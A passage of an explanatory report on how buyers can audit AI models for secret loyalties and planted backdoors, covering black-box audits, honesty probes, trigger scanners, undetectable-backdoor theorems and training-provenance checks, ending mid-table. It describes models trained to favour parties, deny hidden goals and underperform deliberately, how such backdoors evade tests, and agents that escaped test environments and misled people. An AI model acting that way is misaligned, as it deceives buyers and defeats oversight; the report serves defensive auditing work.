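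A search this large also needs matched controls, because many combinations are tested and some could look suspicious by chance. Suppose an honest model gives a loyal-looking answer in 10% of runs, and the auditor investigates any combination with at least 8 such answers in 20 runs. Among 2,000 combinations, fewer than one would reach that threshold by chance. A real loyalty that appeared in 50% of runs would reach it 87% of the time, and one that appeared in 40% would reach it 58% of the time. But if the honest model gives loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs, as the small original model did, nearly all 2,000 combinations would look suspicious. The auditor therefore has to compare beneficiaries under the same condition instead of using a fixed threshold. The search already includes 50 beneficiaries for every condition, and they can serve as controls for each other if they are comparable.

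The auditor can save work by running each combination five times and adding the other 20 runs only where at least one answer looked loyal. If honest answers look loyal 10% of the time, this takes about 26,000 audits instead of 40,000. The first five runs have about an 8% chance of missing a loyalty that appears in 40% of runs.

Even an exhaustive search can fail if the auditor's conversations don't resemble the ones that switch the loyalty on. Lamerton and Roger made three further versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, which acted on their loyalty in 56% to 65% of the prepared test conversations. In Petri's conversations, two of these versions never did so in 20 audits and the third did so three times, even with both the politician and the condition known. The researchers consider this unreliability a limitation of their models and expect that a well-resourced attacker could build a loyalty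 that activates more reliably. The result gives auditors a reason to start from records of the organisation's own work, with names and details changed, instead of having a program invent every situation.

A carelessly built loyalty is easier to find. Another version of the same model also acted for other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, most readily for those who resembled the intended politician. The judge model probably overcounted, and Lamerton and Roger put the true figure closer to 13. An auditor with the wrong name on the list might still notice something odd about such a model, but would learn almost nothing from the more carefully built versions.

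### What investigators find without being told where to look

In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it. The three teams that could examine the weights and the training data all discovered the objective. The fourth had only black-box access and failed. This is a good argument for demanding more access, but a comparison with only one black-box team can't establish how much more to demand. It also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, because the successful teams had both.

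In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model, which allowed them to repeat the audit thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. These behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, a bias towards self-promotion, and a habit of giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator model could chat with the trained model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

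| Tool in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the suspect to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes beginnings of answers for the suspect | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Changing the suspect's internal activity to make it more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

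The three most successful tools use black-box methods similar to some that found nothing in Lamerton and Roger's audits when the politician was unknown. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the behaviours in *AuditBench* appear in ordinary answers. For example, a model that flatters every user will do so in any conversation. Another is that the helper model produced many varied prompts, whereas Lamerton and Roger used ten for each technique. When the investigator had to write its own texts for the suspect model to continue, success fell to about the level of ordinary chat, and in two thirds of those audits the investigator never used the tool.

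The habit of praising Anthropic researchers is a form of favouritism. The investigator rarely found it through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when a helper got the audited model to write the users' side of the conversation, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 audits of another. This method is useful to a buyer because the auditor didn't have to name the beneficiary first.

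The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A dishonest seller would choose the training method that is hardest to audit, so 22.2% is the more relevant figure. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

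Success is also easier in *AuditBench* than in practice. A buyer who received ten guesses would have to test each one without knowing whether the model had a hidden behaviour at all. All 56 models in the benchmark had one, so it can't measure how often the investigator would make a convincing accusation against a model that didn't. The tool meant to make models more honest often made them report faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

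White-box tools helped with some models. One of them breaks the activity inside the network into features that a person can label. It raised detection of a hidden bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 audits to 8 in 16, because features related to regulation led the investigator to the subject. But two of the black-box tools found the same bias in 15 of 16. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar pattern in models that concealed a piece of information. Black-box methods worked best in two of their three settings and white-box methods in the third. An audit is worth doing even without the weights, and a buyer who has them should still spend much of the budget on prompts.

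An auditor with access to a model's weights can train it to be more honest and then question it. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work* that such training can erase the deceptive behaviour the auditor wants to measure. The model then looks honest because the training has changed it. An auditor who tries this should work on a copy, and shouldn't treat an honest answer from that copy as evidence about the model the buyer will use.

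### Detecting a false denial from internal activity

A loyal model and an honest one can deny a loyalty in exactly the same words. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the activity inside the network, tries to tell them apart. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a very simple probe for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, they needed neither the trigger nor an example of the harmful behaviour. They took pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with yes in one and no in the other. If $h(x)$ is the activity at one layer of the network at the end of text $x$, the probe is the difference between the two averages,

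$$u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{yes}}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{no}}[h(x)].$$

To check a new text, the auditor measures how far the model's activity on that text points in the direction $u$. This probe detected when the models were about to misbehave, but the auditor still had to run them on prompts containing the trigger. Such a probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for examining one that is behaving well.

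Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, came closer to a white-box test for commercial favouritism. They trained larger probes on more than 150,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model's last answer contradicted something it had been told. They tested the probes on eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. One of these models steers business customers who ask about computing power towards Bird Labs, an invented cloud provider, but behaves like the original model with users of the free version. The system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't normally see, indicates which kind of customer is asking.

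The researchers asked each model about its real goal and about goals it didn't have, so some denials were lies and others were true. When the system prompt indicated a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of the Bird Labs model's lies and 2% of its true denials. If a buyer asked such a model about 50 possible beneficiaries, one of them real, the probe would probably flag the real one and, on average, one other. The buyer could then run matched tests on those two companies instead of all 50, which would be much less work.

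When the system prompt indicated a free user, the same probe detected only 2% of the false denials, no higher than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a separate persona for free users, which in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. An auditor using a free trial account would therefore have learned nothing about how the model treats paying customers. The buyer should run the audit with the system prompt, account type and tools that its own staff will use.

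A similar problem arose with a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. The probe scored 63% on the model's denials, where 50% is guessing, but 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The model came from an earlier paper, *Did You Lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), which had found that its models of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. The goal was clearly present when mathematics came up, but the probe missed it in a conversation about something else. An auditor who wants to ask about a preferred supplier should probably do so in the middle of a procurement task.

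Probes reached at least 90% on five of the eight models, on the same scale. But a much simpler measure did about as well overall. The auditor asks the model whether it answered truthfully, and then compares the probabilities it assigns to the two possible replies,

$$\log p(\text{admits lying}) - \log p(\text{denies lying}).$$

The median score across the eight models was 91.3% for this measure and 90.8% for the most elaborate probe. A buyer can calculate this measure without the weights if the service reports the probabilities of the model's words, so it is worth trying before paying anyone to build a probe.

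These results conflict with those of Cooney, Africa and Irving, who found probes ineffective on seven of the same models. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute their success to more varied training data and more powerful probes. That is plausible, but a buyer should wait for someone else to repeat the result. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each model's alarm threshold using denials they knew to be true. A buyer could instead use the model's denials about made-up companies, to which it can't be loyal, although it may react differently to names it has never seen.

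Lamerton and Roger suggest that probes might succeed where their own audits failed, but apparently nobody has published a test of probes on their models. The models' loyalty is inactive in most conversations, like that of the Bird Labs model with free users, so a probe might miss it in the same way.

### Scanning for a trigger phrase

In February 2026 Microsoft presented a scanner that looks for a trigger phrase in a delivered model. It uses three differences between backdoored and clean models:

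- The trigger draws the model's attention almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes much more predictable.
- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. When an auditor feeds them the markers that normally structure a chat, they may reproduce fragments of these examples, including the trigger.
- Part of the trigger is often enough. In some models a single fragment of the phrase activates the backdoor.

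The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they produce the other effects. The auditor needs the model's weights but doesn't have to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour, or train anything. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than many commercial models, and reports that it worked with few false alarms.

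The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says that triggers with varied results, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and that the method may miss other kinds of backdoor. Hidden favouritism will often be hard to find this way, because an assistant that favours a supplier writes a different assessment for every tender. Its trigger may also be the supplier's name, which occurs in normal work, or a situation that no single phrase describes. A clean result therefore makes a secret trigger phrase less likely, but it is only weak evidence that the assistant treats suppliers equally.

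The first step of the scan could still be useful on its own. If a seller used example conversations to train a model to favour a company, the model might reproduce parts of them, much as the suspect model in *AuditBench* produced users from Anthropic. An auditor could count how often each company appears in the recovered text. Nobody seems to have tested this on secret loyalties, and a famous company would appear often even if the model had no loyalty to it.

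### How serious the threat is

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that researchers neglect the problem. Its summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, finds weaknesses in every current layer of defence. Innocent-looking training examples can pass on a loyalty, and an insider could tamper with the system that monitors the model in use. Behavioural tests need a well-chosen list of beneficiaries, realistic situations and matched controls, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers who look inside the network know what to look for, which is whether the model gives one person or company special weight in its decisions. But they may struggle to distinguish this from ordinary knowledge about that person or company, and a narrow loyalty may leave few traces.

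The harm a hidden loyalty could do depends on the model's abilities. Forethought's *ML Research Directions for Preventing Catastrophic Data Poisoning* predicts that such attacks will become potentially catastrophic once AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research. A secretly loyal model could then tamper with the development of its successors and pass the loyalty on. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for someone across many situations. That judgement looks less secure after events in 2026. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite AI agents that escaped from their test environments, broke into the systems of companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. None of these incidents shows loyalty to a particular person. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says it is still an open question whether anyone can build a model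 that is dependably loyal and chooses for itself when and how to act.

Defenders have some advantages against a secret loyalty that they wouldn't have against harmful goals a model developed by accident. A secret loyalty serves someone, and only a limited number of people and organisations have both a motive and access to the training. The position paper calls the threat addressable for this reason. A city buying a procurement assistant, for example, might only need to consider the seller, its owners and a few dozen bidders. This approach helps much less if the beneficiary is a foreign government acting through obscure companies, and even a short list of beneficiaries doesn't reduce the number of conditions that might trigger the favouritism.

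Defenders can also train models with hidden loyalties themselves, study what traces the training leaves, and look for the same traces in a purchased model. Relying on this too much is risky, because *AuditBench* found that tools that worked on models trained in one way often failed on models trained in another. Unlike an accident, a deliberate attack also exposes the attacker to the risk of being caught and excluded from future work, though a foreign intelligence service can send someone else.

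Models from different makers are unlikely to be loyal to the same party, and this is the advantage an ordinary buyer can use most easily. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments buy from several suppliers. Suppose a city gives 200 past tenders to its procurement assistant and to another company's model, and the two choose different winners in 40 of them. If the city's assistant prefers the same bidder in 25 of those 40, the city has reason to suspect a loyalty to that bidder, without having had to guess the bidder in advance. The two models may just weight price and experience differently, so the city should then resubmit that bidder's tenders under other names. Before paying for the second model, it should ask both sellers which model their product is built on, because two products built on the same model could share a loyalty.

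## Mathematical limits on finding a planted backdoor

The auditors of language models often failed because they didn't know whom the model favoured or under what condition. A bigger budget or a better list of suspects might have helped them, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a malicious training service can hide a backdoor from every practical test. In their loan example, changing the last digits of the amount requested could win approval.

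### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. One is the procedure that the customer ordered. The other returns a similar-looking model along with a secret key, and whoever holds the key can change an input slightly so that the model reverses its decision. Write $h$ for an honestly trained model, $\tilde h$ for a backdoored one, and $A$ for a test that examines a model and reports 1 if it judges the model to be rigged. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

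$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\bigr| \le \text{a negligible amount}.$$

Such a test flags rigged and honest models equally often, so its result is useless. "Efficient" and "negligible" both refer to a security parameter $n$, which the seller can raise by using a longer key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. An amount is negligible if it eventually shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for every $k$. The definition includes efficient tests that nobody has invented yet.

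### Why a black-box tester can't find the trigger

For testers with black-box access, the theorem applies to any model and relies on digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of digits that shows who approved a message. Producing a valid one takes a private key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The backdoored model behaves differently from the original only when the input contains a valid signature, so a tester without the private key has to forge a signature to see any difference.

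Suppose a guess succeeds with a probability of $2^{-128}$, a common security level. The tester then needs about $10^{39}$ runs for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger, by the $3/p$ rule for random testing. A computer that had run a trillion tests a second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing it.

Choosing inputs more cleverly doesn't help either, because any efficient method of finding a triggering input would also forge signatures, which the proof assumes is impossible. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Even a bank that catches several doctored applications can't use them to make a new one.

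A buyer with the weights is much better off. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the part of the model that checks signatures is easy to find by inspecting the weights. An inspector who finds it could probably use it to screen incoming applications, since checking a signature takes only the public key. The black-box theorem should therefore worry buyers of hosted models and sealed boxes most.

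### When the weights don't help

The white-box theorem is a stronger guarantee because it holds even when the tester has every weight and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two simple kinds of model. One, random Fourier features, passes the inputs through a layer of randomly chosen cosine waves and learns only how much weight to give each result. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In the Fourier case, the malicious trainer runs the customer's algorithm on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell these from truly random numbers, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. Spectral signatures, the detection method that failed on the rigged car in *Stop-and-Go*, would fail here too.

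Unlike with the signature backdoor, anyone who has seen a single doctored input can use this backdoor on any other input. A seller with many paying customers would soon lose control of it.

### What this means for robustness certificates

A bank might ask for a certificate that small changes to an application can't reverse the model's decision. Some training methods aim for this property, called adversarial robustness. Suppose one of them achieved it perfectly, and a seller planted an undetectable backdoor in a model trained that way. Someone with the key could then reverse the rigged model's decision on any application with a small change, yet no efficient test could distinguish that model from the robust one. A certifier who passes the robust model would therefore pass the rigged one too.

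For a certifier with black-box access, this argument applies to every training method, including future ones. A certifier who can read the weights might refuse any model that contains a signature check, so for that certifier the argument works only where a white-box theorem applies. The bank can still measure how the model reacts to ordinary typing errors, but a good result doesn't show that nobody holds a key.

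### What the theorems leave open

The 2022 white-box theorem applies only to models whose weights are drawn from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) objects that the weights of a pre-trained model follow no such distribution, and also criticises the lack of experiments on real architectures.

Later work has narrowed this gap. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. Its guarantee is statistical, so it would hold even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Another group's method works for arbitrary neural networks and language models, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can tell apart two that behave identically. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this technique as still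 impractical. Some language models also have hidden behaviour that no efficient tester can trigger, even with the weights. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, these don't achieve full white-box undetectability, so an inspector might still notice that someone has altered the model.

The theorems also don't show that the backdoors in other experiments, or in products on sale, are this strong. Tree search found triggers in most of the rigged controllers, and the investigators in *AuditBench* identified many of the hidden behaviours, so those were not undetectable in this sense. A seller needs much more skill to plant a cryptographic backdoor than to train a model on a few thousand biased examples.

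### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer might try to clean a model without knowing whether it is rigged. Further training is the obvious method, but it's unreliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network, at about the same size and with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers and the standard training method can't change it. A buyer would probably notice that such a network learned nothing from new data. But most signature backdoors survive further training even without this trick, because the new data contain no valid signatures.

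One remedy is to add random noise to each input, run the model several times and average the answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but more noise makes the model less accurate. A seller who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to require a larger change.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further weakness, using the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The seller has given the model a secret whitelist of people whose returns it always passes. If the model passes every return that resembles a favoured person's, adding noise won't help, because all the noisy copies get the same false answer.

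Their alternative is to ask the model about other cases and work out the answer from those. They illustrate this with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number such as 7, asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

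The same idea works for a model whose correct scores are close to a weighted sum of its inputs. To score one person's tax return, the buyer picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it, has the model score them, and calculates the return's score by extending the line. The buyer does this several times and takes the median. The model never receives the return itself, and each point on its own looks like a random case, so a rule reserved for a few people is unlikely to affect its score.

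The buyer is guaranteed essentially the same answers whether or not the seller rigged the model. This guarantee requires only black-box access to the model, but it holds only if two conditions are met. The model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can test, and the correct answers must follow a pattern of a known kind, which the buyer usually has to assume.

| Correct answers are close to | New labelled cases needed | Main cost |
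|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum of $n$ inputs | None | Errors can grow by a factor of $20n$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ inputs | None | Errors can grow by a factor of the order of $(nd^2)^d$ |
| A simple yes-or-no rule, such as a shallow decision tree | Some | The supplied model must be almost perfect |

If the score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs, a buyer who wants every score to be accurate to within 4 points needs a model accurate to 0.01 points in most cases. An improved version of the method makes errors grow less if the noise in the correct answers is harmless. It also prevents the seller from pushing a chosen person's score up or down on average.

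For yes-or-no rules, the proof works only if the supplied model's error rate is at most $(\tau/12)^2$, where $\tau$ measures how simple the rule is and can't exceed 1. Even for the simplest rules, the model must be right at least 99.3% of the time. For a decision tree that asks up to three questions, $\tau$ can be as low as 1/4, which raises the required accuracy to 99.96%. The tax model in the paper's example is 90% accurate, so this theorem doesn't protect the tax authority. A tighter proof might allow a higher error rate.

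The theorems also assume that the inputs are spread evenly over their range, which tax returns are not. Where the assumptions hold, the buyer may not need the seller's model. If the correct score is a weighted sum of 20 inputs, a few hundred past cases are probably enough to estimate the weights directly.

No method of removing a backdoor can beat training from scratch on every kind of data. Even if the supplied model always answers correctly, cleaning it amounts to learning the correct answers by querying it, and an older theorem shows that without assumptions about the data, queries are hardly more useful than random examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that removal methods could work on real models in the future.

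### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A buyer could also leave the backdoor in place and try to recognise the trigger when it appears. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The attacker chooses an original model, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and builds an altered model that answers differently on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender, who can read the model's weights, receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with its trigger, and has to say which.

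If computing time doesn't matter, the defender can learn the model's behaviour afresh from a small random sample of its own answers, and use the result to predict its answer to the suspicious input. The sample is unlikely to include any altered cases. The defender repeats this many times and raises the alarm if most of the predictions contradict the model. The proof puts the chance of a wrong verdict at about

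$$15\,d\,\varepsilon$$

or less. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which models of this type can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. With $d = 100$ and one altered case in a million, the chance is at most 0.15%. With one altered case in 1,000, the formula gives more than 1 and guarantees nothing. A better method could reduce the 15, but not the dependence on $d\varepsilon$. Since $d$ grows with the number of weights, the guarantee is useless for a large neural network unless the trigger is extraordinarily rare.

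The method in this proof is also far too slow to use in practice. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for every type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For decision trees with evenly spread inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. The defender counts the checks the tree makes before reaching an output, because singling out one rare case takes many checks. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching one that is 20 or more checks deep.

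There is a proof that no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size if one-way functions and obfuscation are possible. A large neural network can do much of what a general program can, so a buyer shouldn't expect an efficient defence that works for all large networks.

The random choice of trigger is a serious limitation for a buyer worried about favouritism, because a seller who wants to help a particular fleet chooses the trigger first. Christiano and colleagues admit that defence is impossible if the attacker can do this, because the original and altered models become interchangeable. Only the specification, not a traffic controller's behaviour, can show whether someone altered a neutral design to favour the fleet or the design gave the fleet priority from the start. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* lets the attacker choose the case but not the correct answers, which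 is closer to a rigged purchase.

### Backdoors planted only through training examples

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a more encouraging result. It considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the hidden behaviour. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from 10,000 labelled examples, the same training can teach a defender's model to recognise it from the same number. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn.

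Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, and both sets of models scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing.

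The defender still has to get labelled examples of the trigger. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers and labelled each one by how the backdoored model responded. When the trigger was one or two phrases, these labels worked as well as perfect ones. When it was three to eight phrases that all had to appear together, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and most attempts failed when it was ten.

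A malicious seller can write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as well as change the labels. Kaneko's theorem therefore protects a buyer mainly against an insider or outsider who can only change the training data. It also implies that auditors who uncover enough favoured decisions could use them to train a classifier to find the rest.

### Secret keys and natural triggers

None of these papers applies its theorems to a favoured fleet or bidder, so the advice below is an inference from them. A signature backdoor needs room in the input for the signature, and Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the input is longer than the signature. A buyer who controls what reaches the model can restrict the input so that a signature doesn't fit.

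Suppose the bank rounds loan amounts to the nearest 1,000, up to 100,000, and takes addresses from an official register, so that applicants can't vary the spelling. If the amount is the only thing an applicant can freely choose, there are 100 possible versions of each application. That is too few to hold a secure signature, and the bank can run all 100 to see whether the decision changes in a way that makes no sense. A city can similarly replace the code that vehicles send to its traffic signals with a plain yes or no for buses and ambulances.

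This removes only some routes. A ten-page bid has room for many signatures, so an office assistant is much harder to protect than a loan model. The buyer could extract the price, delivery date and other required facts into a fixed form and give the assistant only that, though the form might leave out something useful. A controller with memory might also piece together a code from many readings, each too short to carry it alone, so the buyer should limit how much a single party can vary its signals over time as well as within one message.

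A natural trigger, such as a fleet's identity, needs no key, because every van already carries it. Nobody at the fleet has to know about the favour, and simplifying the inputs may not hide the vans' identity. But this kind of favour can't be undetectable in the cryptographic sense, at least if honest training would produce an even-handed controller. An undetectable backdoor must leave the controller's behaviour unchanged on practically all ordinary inputs, and this one affects the 2% of trips that the fleet makes. An undetectable backdoor must also evade every efficient test, but a tester who happened to suspect the right fleet would detect this one with a paired test.

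The number of possibilities is also manageable. With 200 vehicle operators and 100 conditions, the city has 20,000 combinations to try, compared with about $3 \times 10^{38}$ possible values of a 128-bit key. So the theorems are no reason to give up testing for favouritism. But the buyer can't learn from them which fleet to suspect, and if a rule needs several conditions at once, there may still be too many combinations to try.

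A seller could combine the two kinds of trigger, so that the controller favours the fleet only when its vans also send a secret code. A paired test with invented signals would then find nothing, because the tester's imitation van wouldn't send the code. The city should record what real vans send and replay it to a copy of the controller. The copy will respond as the original did if the city also restores what the original had in memory. The city can then replace the whole message with another operator's and see whether the lights respond differently. This scheme also requires someone at the fleet to install the code in the vans, so more people could reveal it.

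## Checking how the model was trained

A buyer who can't certify the finished model can ask the seller for evidence of how it was trained. People can read training data and code, so they may find favouritism there that no practical test would find in the weights. But all this evidence comes from the seller, the party under suspicion, so the buyer has to ask which lies each method rules out.

| Evidence | Who must cooperate | Lie it rules out |
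|---|---|---|
| Signed record of data and code | The seller | Changing the story of the training afterwards |
| Inspection of the data | The seller, who opens the data to an auditor | Passing off plainly biased data as neutral |
| Proof that links the data to the weights | The seller's engineers, from before training starts | Declaring one dataset and training on another |
| Training on attested hardware | The seller and the chip maker | Running a different program from the declared one |
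| Outside evaluator at the seller | The seller's management and staff | Concealing decisions that no file records |
| Retraining by the buyer | The seller, who hands over data and code | Hiding something in the delivered weights alone |

The table is ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive, but the order depends on the model. For a small traffic controller, retraining may well cost less than a proof.

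### A signed record

The seller calculates a cryptographic checksum for each data file, each version of the training code and each checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). It signs and dates the list of checksums and deposits it with the buyer or a notary. In a later dispute, the buyer asks for a file, recalculates its checksum and compares it with the one on the list. The seller can keep the files secret until then, because a checksum reveals practically nothing about a long file.

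The seller has to deposit the checksums during training, because a list delivered with the finished model may describe a training run that never took place.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where and when each piece of web text was collected, which model wrote any synthetic text, and every filter or change the developer applied. They would also like to keep the weights and the data used at every step, but expect this to take too much storage. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, so saving it after each of 18,000 steps would take about 250 terabytes. Saving 18 checkpoints would take about 250 gigabytes.

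A signed record can still be incomplete, as Volkswagen's application to the regulators was. The signature helps mainly because the seller can't later deny what it declared.

The seller may also have no tamper-proof training record to sign. According to a January 2026 research note for Forethought, leading AI companies probably neither tracked all their training data in a tamper-proof way nor reliably prevented someone from swapping a deployed model for another. The note predicted that companies would probably track their data by the time secretly loyal models could cause a catastrophe, because AI would have sped up the engineering work.

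### Reading the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can draw random samples, check them against the signed record and have a language model flag suspicious ones for a person to read. Lamerton and Roger tried this kind of screening on the data used to train their loyal models. They mixed the poisoned conversations, which taught the loyalty, with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 at random from each mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

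| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

As the poison got rarer, the share of correct alarms fell from 71% to 60% and then to 33%, but these percentages come from very few alarms. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 36% to 92%, 23% to 88% and 6% to 79%, so the results don't establish that rarer poison makes screening less precise, though one would expect it to. If the samples contained the expected number of poisoned conversations, the top rating also missed more than half of them.

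An auditor can miss half the poisoned conversations and still find the problem, because one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, as Lamerton and Roger point out. In the most diluted mix, about 1 conversation in 100 was both poisoned and rated 5. At that rate, an auditor who screens 299 conversations has a 95% chance of flagging at least one that is poisoned, and can expect about six false alarms. One person can read all the flagged conversations in an afternoon.

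Screening becomes much harder when poisoned documents are even rarer. Suppose 250 are hidden among 10 million documents, and the screening model flags a third of them along with 2% of the clean documents. The auditor then has about 200,000 flagged documents, of which 83 are poisoned. Better filters help, but a seller can respond by adding more poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poisoned text, a seller could get past it by poisoning only about 0.0003% of the training data of a very large model.

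The conversations in this experiment also encouraged political violence, which a model looking for concerning content should recognise, but a conversation in which an assistant recommends a decent supplier is not concerning in itself. To look for commercial favouritism, the auditor should count how often the data mention each party on the buyer's list of suspects and how often the outcome is good for that party, then compare the results with those for similar companies. Some harmful training data look innocuous even to a careful reader, so finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something.

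A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset to inspect. Its behaviour comes from the reward and the simulator, and the auditor can read the code for both. A reward that depends on who operates a vehicle needs an explanation, as does a simulator that treats one operator's vehicles differently.

Even data that look harmless are worth keeping for an audit of the finished model, like the one by Marks and colleagues.

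### Proving that the declared data produced the weights

A dishonest seller could show the auditor clean data and deliver a model trained on something else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that supplies training data, gives the example of a developer who trains on private data first and on the trust's data afterwards. The declared data is then only part of what the model was trained on.

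Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check this:

1. Before training, the seller combines the checksums of all data items with a number of its own choice into a seed. A public formula turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the seller saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the seller gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
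4. The auditor recalculates the seed and checks that the training began with the right weights and followed the right order.
5. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows traces of the data that supposedly came just before it, and retrains suspicious segments.

The seed makes it very hard for the seller to invent an innocent dataset that leads to the same weights, because changing a single character in the data changes the starting weights and the whole order of the training examples. It should also rule out the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a model's random numbers, since the seller can no longer choose those numbers freely. Choi and colleagues didn't test this.

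The test for traces relies on the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just seen. If $L(d, W)$ is the error of a model with weights $W$ on a piece of text $d$, the auditor calculates

$$M(d, W) = \text{average error on text kept out of training} - L(d, W).$$

For honest checkpoints, $M$ is highest on average just after the model has trained on $d$, then declines as training continues. The auditor needs to test only 1% of the data, so these checks use about 1.3% as much computing power as the training did.

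Retraining gives stronger evidence about a segment, but it never reproduces the weights exactly, because of small random differences in how the hardware calculates. The auditor therefore has to allow some error. If training took the weights from $W_{i-1}$ to $W_i$ according to the seller, and the auditor's own attempt ends at $\hat W_i$, the segment passes if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac12\bigl(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\bigr)} < \varepsilon.$$

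This compares the gap between the two results with the distance that the weights moved during the segment.

Choi and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in a training run with 18 segments. They simulated four kinds of lie.

| What the seller did | What exposed it |
|---|---|
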